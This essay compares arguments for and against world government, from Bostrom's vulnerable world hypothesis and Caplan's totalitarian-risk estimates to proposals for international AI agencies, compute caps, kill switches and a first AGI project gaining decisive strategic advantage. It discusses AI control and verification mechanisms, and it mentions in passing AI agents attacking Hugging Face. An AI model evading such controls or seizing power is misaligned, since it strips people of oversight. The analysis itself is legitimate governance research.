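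The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

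- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group that sets out to do something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

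Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Intensive policing in every country, and a global authority if any country refuses |
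| 2a | Powerful states can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | Nuclear weapons that give a safe victory to whoever strikes first | A global authority over states |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | A global authority over states, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses the technology |

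Bostrom considers milder remedies before he turns to policing and global authority. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,300 such people. Halving their number would leave more than 4,000, still enough for a catastrophe if each can destroy a city. Bostrom guesses that halving the group would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone.

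Nick Bostrom describes how far policing might have to go in the worst cases. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

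Domestic policing cannot solve a Type 2a problem, because the danger comes from the governments that control the police. Each government may know that everyone would be safer if nobody struck first, but still fear that another will. More control at home could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom's remedy is an institution that can forbid every state to use the weapon. It might order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors everywhere, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

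Some Type 1 problems would also need such an institution. If a single release of a virus could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom calls what is needed "effective global governance", but it goes far beyond the voluntary rules and agencies that the phrase usually describes. An institution that can impose its will on any state is a world government, even if it deals with only a few subjects. Bostrom adds that a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also satisfy his hypothesis.

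Bostrom concedes serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority suppress everyone who lives or thinks differently. A world government would be remote from the people it ruled and might drift from their interests. It would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He says his argument supports stronger policing and global authority roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he does not estimate.

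### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The American economist Bryan Caplan fears world government more than the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines governments that tried to control and remake their entire populations. By his figures, they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Maoist China. The main ones did not last long, and he asks whether this was due to the system itself or to luck.

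Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. The Soviet and Chinese systems changed when new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, although they could have done so.

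He thinks the most important reason for their change of heart was that freer countries existed. Senior officials, who included the rulers' likely successors, were the most likely to see these countries for themselves, and they could tell that life there was richer and happier. A totalitarian regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did. But then it could not borrow new ideas and would fall behind, perhaps so far that its rivals could overthrow it at little risk.

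Under a world government they would not have to choose. Officials would have no better-run country to compare with their own, and the regime could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks that a world of a few totalitarian states, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable. He also thinks that technology might help a regime screen its future leaders for loyalty, or keep one dictator alive indefinitely.

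The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. He counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation, because its members fell together. North Korea is a difficult case for him. Its rulers have stayed in place beside a far richer and freer South Korea, which suggests that free rivals protect people less than he believes. But it has also passed power from father to son twice, the second time after he wrote, which suggests that a totalitarian regime can solve the problem of succession. Caplan also quotes Orwell's remark that hostile super-states "prop one another up", because foreign enemies keep their followers loyal. A world tyranny would lose that support, since it would have no foreign enemy to blame.

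### Nowhere to go

Rival countries are also places to escape to. In his essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin compares moving abroad with voting. A voter almost never decides an election, but someone who emigrates gets a different government, and so has good reason to learn about that government before moving. Governments that want to keep workers and investment also have to compete for them. Somin points out that democracy would not fully replace this protection, because democratic governments adopt bad policies too and a world democracy might not stay democratic.

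Losing the option to leave is a real loss, but it is easy to overstate. Most people who would like to leave a poor or badly governed country cannot, because richer countries will not let them in. The option also helps least under the worst governments. Communist regimes made it hard for anyone to travel abroad, so their subjects were stuck much as they would be under a world state. Somin accepts that a world government might open borders between its provinces, which could give many people more choice than they have now. He doubts it would, because many governments restrict movement within their own countries, and he thinks states can open their borders without a world government.

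He also expects the danger of dictatorship to build up over time. He writes that if a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37 per cent. He understates his case, because 37 per cent is the chance that democracy would survive, and the chance of dictatorship would be 63 per cent. He thinks the yearly risk could well be higher than 1 per cent, since most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

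### Comparing the risks

Preventing a catastrophe and avoiding a tyranny are both worth something, so the two arguments can go into one comparison. A world government lowers the expected loss only if

fall in catastrophe risk × cost of a catastrophe > rise in tyranny risk × cost of a tyranny.

A comparison of the risks of catastrophe and tyranny has to cover the same period for both. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. On these figures, uniting today's countries into one adds 24.9 percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

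If a thousand-year tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, a world government would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years by more than 24.9 percentage points. That threshold would be about 12.5 points if the tyranny were half as bad, and nearly 50 if it were twice as bad.

The table shows the reduction for three levels of yearly risk, assuming that the risk stays constant and that the catastrophe, like human extinction, can happen only once.

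| Yearly risk without a world government | Chance over 1,000 years | Reduction if a world government halves the yearly risk | Reduction if it removes nine-tenths of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 0.7 points | 36.8 points |
| 0.1 per cent | 63.2 per cent | 23.9 points | 53.7 points |
| 0.01 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 4.6 points | 8.5 points |

If catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad, a world government passes the test in only two of the six cases, and in both it removes nine-tenths of a fairly high risk. Halving a yearly risk of 1 per cent achieves almost nothing over a thousand years, because the catastrophe will almost certainly still happen, only later. If the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, a world government would not be worth having even if it removed the risk completely.

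But the result depends heavily on Caplan's 25 per cent, which he calls guesswork. If a world government added only a tenth as much risk of tyranny, about 2.5 points, it would pass in five of the six cases. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a "highly simplified calculation" to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, though its definition of the term may differ somewhat from Caplan's. Somin says only that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is "far less than 50%".

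Caplan's figures are also hard to reconcile. If a single world country has a 25 per cent chance of ending in lasting totalitarianism, his overall estimate of 5 per cent implies at most a 20 per cent chance of such a country forming. Yet in the same chapter he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than a 50 per cent chance, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent. He may have been thinking of a world government under which countries kept some independence, which is what most federalists want, but he gives no separate figure for that.

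The alternative to a world government may be a few large blocs, as Orwell expected, rather than today's number of countries. Caplan thinks such a world could also be stably totalitarian but does not say how likely that is. If the chance were 5 per cent, a world government would add 20 percentage points to the risk instead of 24.9.

The harm that a catastrophe or a tyranny would do is just as uncertain. Caplan points out that three-quarters of Cambodians survived three years under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime relative to population, but he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Somebody who cares mainly about how many people ever live will disagree, since a tyranny, unlike extinction, can end. The kind of catastrophe also matters, because civilisation could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people and then suffer the same loss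 again. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, such disasters would happen about ten times in a thousand years, and halving the risk would prevent about five of them. Counting every disaster therefore favours world government much more than the table does.

The formula also treats the two dangers as separate, although each can cause the other. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news, which is partly why Stalin ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that turned totalitarian might therefore be worse at preventing the disasters it was created to prevent. Catastrophes also help tyrants. Bostrom thinks that after easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A country might then adopt the surveillance even without a world government.

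*Democratising Risk*, an essay on the study of human extinction, asks researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly. The calculation is useful mainly for that. It shows which guesses a person must make to think world government is a good idea, but it cannot show whether that person is right. Caplan wrote in a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics website, that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger that campaigns against global threats would end in totalitarianism. He added that the only threat in the book that gave him pause was nuclear war, which is the disaster that most supporters of world government have wanted to prevent.

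### Making the choice less stark

A world government could be designed to be less dangerous, or the world could become safer without one. For the second, Bostrom himself suggests *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Researchers could improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and avoid work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium. A few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Reducing risks in this way would leave less for a world government to do.

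*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that giving power to a global government would probably increase the overall risk of extinction. That could be right, since a state with complete surveillance has no special reason to use it for public health. But protection often has to work everywhere, because an attack has to succeed only once. Bostrom thinks defensive technology will not be enough where destruction stays easier than defence even after both have matured.

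Somin prefers agreements among the major powers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and the United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan could cut greenhouse gas emissions substantially even if other countries did nothing. Such agreements work for Type 2b problems, where a few countries that refuse to help do limited harm, but not for a virus that anyone could make in the one country that refused. They have also done poorly on nuclear weapons, even though the Cold War had only two superpowers and both knew how much danger they were in.

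Federal limits are meant to make a world government safer. Somin replies that such limits tend to give way, especially in a crisis, and that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time. But all three countries are still democracies after more than a century, which supports the other side. In an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he conceded that no totalitarian movement had ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy. A new world federation would not be long-established, however, and its first few decades would probably be the most dangerous. The Chicago committee's 1948 draft constitution already allowed the government to suspend free speech in an emergency.

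Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a world government after a black ball appeared. Countries can take decades to negotiate a treaty, whereas a blogger might explain tomorrow how to misuse a new discovery in biology. He suggests building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that its existence would make oppression more likely. Caplan worries about the opposite mistake, in which people set up a world government because of dangers that turn out to be exaggerated. That government might then be impossible to remove.

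A narrow mandate is the most promising of these replies, at least for some dangers. Between states, Bostrom says, his argument supports only the power to solve problems of cooperation that would otherwise devastate civilisation. These include great-power wars, races to develop black-ball technologies and the worst damage to shared resources such as the atmosphere. Inside countries, it supports policing only acts that nearly everyone condemns. Such a world government would not need to control schools, taxes or trade. For weapons that only large states can build, it would have to watch only a limited number of governments and sites, so ordinary people could keep their own courts and most of their privacy. For a weapon that anyone could build at home, the mandate could be just as short, but carrying it out would mean watching everybody.

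## Building an international AI authority step by step, 2020–2026

Most proposals for governing AI internationally follow Mitrany's approach, whether or not they mention him. They focus on what job needs doing, what powers an agency would need to do it, and which existing body it should copy, and they set aside the question of world government.

### One agency or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade and environmental treaties to examine whether a single global institution should govern AI. They found good arguments on both sides.

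A single body has more influence than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization's rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with them. No single body oversees environmental treaties, and they have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to countries that cannot afford to send experts to every meeting.

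But central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts, and the round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Companies that want to bend the rules also have only one institution to win over, and if it fails in public, governments may be unwilling to try again. Powerful countries tend to stay out if the rules are strict, but weakening the rules enough to bring them in may mean the body achieves little. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew.

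Cihon and colleagues advised waiting to see whether existing organisations would fill the gaps by themselves, since a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Waiting had worked for trade, where separate treaties eventually merged into the World Trade Organization, but that took nearly half a century, and the advice was less suitable in 2026 than in 2020.

### Four institutions, or one with a monopoly

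Three years later, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed four bodies, each with a precedent, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They openly acknowledged doubts about the proposals.

| Proposed body | Its job | Precedent | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | There is little research to draw on, and governments may politicise it |
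| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency | Standards may lag behind the technology, and countries may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Sharing AI may spread dangerous capabilities |
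| AI Safety Project | Do joint research on making AI safe | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models, and may lose safety researchers to the project |

Only the governance organisation could put much pressure on a country. Ho and colleagues suggest that its members might refuse AI products from countries it had not certified, much as governments close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. This threat is strong against a country that depends on foreign customers, but much weaker against the United States or China, which have huge markets at home.

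*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further. It proposed a consortium that would be the only place on earth where anyone could legally train an AI model above a set amount of computation. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion basic arithmetic operations. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which already measure their customers' use, to block anything larger, and would also control sales of the specialised chips. The consortium's own scientists would work in a facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. They would make systems more capable only after proving the existing ones safe, and all members would share the benefits.

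In *Taking control*, written in the run-up to the 2023 British AI safety summit, Miotti (2025) added a "kill switch". Regulators would hold regular drills to see how fast they could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

MAGIC's closest precedent is the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy. Neither proposal explains how to stop a great power from building the technology itself. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address political feasibility. They also conceded that a monopoly might slow safety research and that wide membership would make secrets harder to keep.

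### What the usual models can compel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the model people mention most. States under its safeguards declare their nuclear material, and its inspectors check the declarations with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the agency cannot compel a state to do anything, and that states may decline its most intrusive inspections. The agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where countries with a veto can protect themselves and their allies, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes. The same paper adds that the agency uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991 partly with help from intelligence services. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

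An "IAEA for AI" would inspect data centres. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a writer named Robinson proposed in 2025 that the UN convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, starting with talks between the United States and China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such an agency would probably depend on consent, as the IAEA does. Another common criticism, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that AI moves faster than institutions do.

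The most serious difficulty is that AI inspectors could count the chips in a building but could not tell from that what the model running on them can do. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can estimate roughly how close a country is to a bomb by counting its centrifuges and testing how far it has enriched its uranium.

CERN has little power over its members beyond making them pay their share of the budget. It has the world's largest particle collider because no country wants to pay for a second one, so nobody had to forbid rivals. A "CERN for AI" would have no such natural monopoly, since several companies can already afford to train the most advanced models. It would be one more competitor unless a treaty banned the others, in which case its monopoly would come from the ban. A joint laboratory that did only safety research would not need a monopoly, but it would have no power over anyone's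 AI.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a less familiar model, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own the network together. Votes depended on expected use. The United States had 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, which had to include some European votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them.

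The 1964 agreement took only two years to negotiate, partly because the Americans left out the UN and developing countries. It was temporary, and the Americans had to promise to renegotiate it. The final agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped their share of the votes at 40 per cent and ended an American company's right to manage the system. Forethought concludes that a country with a large lead may give up some long-term control to get a quick agreement and make the early decisions itself.

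In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill adapted this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes draft treaty text. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes, and nobody outside it could train the most advanced models. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

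The promise to renegotiate is the weakest part of the comparison. In 1964 people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger position later. If AI begins to improve itself, the leader may pull further ahead and have little reason to give up votes. An AI version of Intelsat without China would also not stop the main race. The Soviet Union never joined the original Intelsat and set up a rival in 1971, but the rival stayed small and threatened nobody.

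### A treaty to stop instead of build

By June 2026 Miotti, who runs ControlAI, was calling for countries to jointly prohibit superintelligence, a simpler proposal than a consortium. He argued in Persuasion, an online magazine, that no technical way to control superintelligence was in sight. The countries would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone who refused to comply.

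Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already drafted a treaty of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China in charge of it through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. The treaty would work as follows:

1. Members ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring. Existing models stay in use, but nobody could train another as large as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴.
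2. Police and intelligence services find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to follow because nearly all of the most advanced ones come from a single Taiwanese company, TSMC.
3. Owners move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later show whether they are running an existing model or training a new one.
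4. Members ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. They check this by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.
5. Members deny chips to countries outside the treaty, put sanctions on those that pursue superintelligence, and disrupt their projects if sanctions fail.

By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to reach the banned level, so the limit on small clusters looks reasonable today, but it would not stay reasonable for long. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, one chip could do what 16 do today within two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor those too, which Scher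 and colleagues say would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore consider the ban on research necessary, although they dislike it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same argument for limits on research and considers how to check them. Research is much harder to check than chips, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and is visible from space, while a new algorithm can exist in one person's head. Scher and colleagues are encouraged by the small number of people able to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That is few enough to interview, but still a lot of people for governments to question regularly about their ideas.

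Even limits on chips only indirectly address whether an AI system is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it would be better to approve each system on evidence that it is safe, but that researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough, so it uses the size of the training run instead. Inspection also raises a problem that negotiators faced in 1946, because inspectors who can see everything in a data centre can steal its secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might check a training run without revealing how it works. Baruch and Gromyko had no comparable tool, and if this one works, it would remove one of the main obstacles they faced.

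A ban on training also has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues warn that after that point, the rules would have to cover the use of AI as well as its training, which would mean much more intrusive controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could already do serious damage, and a ban on larger models would not have stopped them.

### Would one task lead to the next?

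In Europe, integration spread from one field to another when governments could separate out a technical task, and members gained from sharing it and had time to get used to the result. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Controlling large numbers of chips is a fairly separate task at first, since few people own them, a handful of companies make them, and most of the economy could carry on as before. But chip controls work only if someone also controls research, so the task would expand. Haas called this kind of expansion spillover, and the pressure for it would be stronger than any that coal and steel produced. Unlike European integration, which mostly spread opportunities, this expansion would spread prohibitions, so AI companies would have strong reasons to lobby against it, and the researchers under investigation would probably help them.

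The gains are also uneven. Countries far behind in AI would give up little and might gain a lot. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the IAEA combines inspection with technical assistance, and both MAGIC and the four-institution plan would similarly offer members access to AI. The leading countries would give up their lead, which France refused to do in Euratom.

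Scher and colleagues answer that the lead is worth less than it looks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also argue that whoever built superintelligence first would endanger everyone, including itself. This is a good argument for a government that thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, but one that thinks the danger is remote will see only what it would lose by pausing, and no amount of practical cooperation on chips is likely to change its mind.

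AI most clearly fails to meet the condition of time. Europe took 35 years to get from the coal and steel treaty to majority voting on a single market. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as past arms control agreements did. They also warn that every year of delay puts more chips in more places and makes a secret project more likely, so the later stages could become impossible while governments are still completing the early ones.

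Intelsat shows that a few allies can agree quickly, but the United States and China are not allies. If they reach an agreement on AI in the next few years, it will be out of fear, as Einstein hoped in 1945, since habits of cooperation will not have had time to form. Functionalism can still help with the agreement's design, because governments that are ready to act will find it easier to hand over one narrow power than to argue about sovereignty in general.

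### When an agency becomes a government

| Body | What it can require of members | What it can do to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | Nothing |
| CERN | Pay a share of the budget | Nothing |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Accept votes on the shared satellites | Nothing |
| MAGIC | Stop all large training runs outside the consortium | Members deny them chips |
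| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs, admit inspectors and restrict research | Members deny them chips, impose sanctions and disrupt their projects |

An agency becomes a government in its field when it can overrule any state there, including the strongest, and no state can escape its decisions by leaving. The IAEA is far from this. Under the draft treaty, a small state that never signed would already be under a government in matters of AI, because the council could shut down a project the state had a legal right to run. The United States and China would have only an agreement between equals, which either could break at the risk of the other's reaction. For them to be under a government too, the council would need the power to outvote them and enough force to impose the result.

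That power could grow gradually. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a higher authority should have only the powers that lower ones have shown they cannot exercise, with safeguards to stop its scope from expanding. An AI agency would find it hard to stay within such limits, because people use AI in nearly everything and the agency would need to oversee smaller and smaller computers as algorithms improved.

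There is still a good case that an AI agency would not grow into a world government. National police and courts could enforce the rules on their own companies, as they do with EU law, so the agency would need inspectors but no police force. The IAEA has inspected reactors for more than sixty years without gaining any say over the rest of its members' energy policy. Some international bodies even lose power, as Intelsat did. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but competitors weakened it and its members privatised it in 2001. Competition could not weaken an AI agency whose job was to prevent competition, so its treaty would need to expire unless members voted to extend it.

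## The first AGI project as a world government, 2025–2026

A world government could arise without a treaty if the first organisation to build AGI became too powerful for the rest of the world to overrule. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which they describe as unfinished, with tentative conclusions. Straus expected the AI itself to set up a world government, but in MacAskill and Hadshar's account the AI does what people tell it, so the outcome depends on who gives the instructions.

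### From laboratory to government

The argument runs as follows:

1. To *align* an AI is to make it pursue the aims that its makers intend. If this is possible, the first project to build AGI has to decide whose wishes the system will follow.
2. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle any case that the written rules left unclear and could change the rules. The board would then control the AGI and whatever the AGI went on to build.
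3. In a large enough intelligence explosion, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, before anyone else has it.
4. This gives the project what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for complete world domination.
5. The board therefore decides what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

The first two steps are close to current practice, since developers already write documents setting out how their models should behave. The third and fourth are much more doubtful. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, in what they admit is speculation, that a project with superintelligence might soon automate over 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force.

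How likely the first AGI project is to become a world government depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. If progress is slow, rivals catch up before the lead is worth much. If it stalls early, the leader has a better product but no means of ruling anyone. If the project needs other people's chips, electricity or factories, those people have a way to stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, but that there isn't enough evidence to rule out one that is all three.

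They think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force, can watch it and can take it over. A government's project has nobody above it, but other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking unless they received the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computers run it. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten because it would have more force and fewer enemies, and it could include every country that matters to the supply of chips.

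They recommend a coalition even though they rank it as the kind of project most likely to become a world government. They are asking which project would govern best if it did become one. Someone who mainly wants to prevent any project from ruling the world could accept the whole argument and still prefer private companies under close government oversight.

### Who should run it

MacAskill and Hadshar want a government to lead because company boards were not designed to hold political power. Control of a private AGI would probably fall to a chief executive, who might outwit or ignore the board, or to a few large shareholders. They also expect the government to take over a successful private project, in haste and without its allies. This is a good argument against companies, but putting a government in charge removes the check that made a company seem safer. Courts, legislatures and voters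 would have to restrain the government instead, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede in a footnote that governments face fewer checks than companies do.

They want several governments to share control so that no single leader can turn the project into a dictatorship. A footnote gives a simple model in which each democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having a leader with authoritarian ambitions, and four countries would have to act together to seize the project. The chance that all four leaders have such ambitions is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

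Multiplying the four risks works only if they are independent, and they are not. Democracy collapsed in several European countries between the world wars, partly for shared reasons. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a common cause would affect all four countries at once, the risk would be about thirty times higher than the model's estimate.

Each government must also be able to stop the others. In MacAskill's plan for an AI version of Intelsat, the United States could use its majority of the votes to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including whom the AI must obey and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each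 would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These safeguards would protect the allies better than votes would. But MacAskill is not sure that splitting the weights is technically feasible, and someone could disconnect a kill switch in an American building.

The allies have bargaining power. The founders would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips and could threaten to withhold supplies. MacAskill thinks such threats seem far-fetched today but would become plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close.

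### Eight orders of magnitude

The third recommendation is to limit the coalition to democracies. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and that pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. They are probably right, though their argument shows only that a wider project would be hard to achieve.

They also argue that little would be lost. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have roughly 770 million people, which gives these results:

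| Change in who has a say | People added | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From one ruler to two | 1 | 0.3 |
| From one ruler to ten | 9 | 1.0 |
| From one ruler to the nine founding countries | 770 million | 8.9 |
| From the nine founding countries to the whole world | 7.5 billion | 1.0 |

The arithmetic is roughly right for a coalition of this size, though for one of only a hundred million, including everyone else would add 1.9. But as a measure of legitimacy it gives absurd results. Letting in the other nine-tenths of humanity would add no more than replacing a dictator with a junta of ten. Giving women the vote, which roughly doubled electorates, would add 0.3, the same as adding a second dictator. Legitimacy depends on whether the people under a government have a say in it, and here 7.5 billion of them would have almost none. MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative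 and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it only as the best that may be feasible.

MacAskill and Hadshar instead use the count to measure the diversity of moral views among those in charge. A logarithm makes more sense for that, because the second hundred million people will mostly hold the same views as the first. But diversity also depends on who is added, and nine rich allies leave out most of the world's Muslims and Hindus, nearly all Africans and everyone in China. The people voting would also be representatives of nine governments at first, which by this measure is about one order of magnitude better than a dictator.

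MacAskill and Hadshar add that most beings who matter morally, such as future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would have no vote under either arrangement. The same could be said of replacing a dictatorship with a democracy in one country, which they rightly consider very important.

Their last argument is that a global democracy might turn authoritarian. They report a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent thought well of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the eight countries most likely to join. The 64 per cent is presumably weighted by population, because a simple average of countries would require support to average about 80 per cent in the other sixteen, which include Sweden and France. With that weighting, India accounts for about two-fifths of the figure. India is a democracy, and China was not in the survey, so the result is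 little evidence of a difference between democracies and other countries.

### Votes, deadlines and promises

Elections rest on the assumption that nobody can produce voters at will. MacAskill and Hadshar expect AI to undermine this, because a country might create digital citizens, or raise children from artificial wombs with robots' help. New Zealand has about 5 million people, and the other eight founding countries have about 760 million between them. If New Zealand's population doubled eight times, it could outvote all of them together, and copying digital citizens could make this possible within months.

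They therefore want to weight countries' votes and then freeze the weights. Giving each country one vote would also stop the multiplication, but it would favour tiny states. They say that around a hundred countries would then have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fewer than seventy members of the United Nations are that small, but the objection holds.

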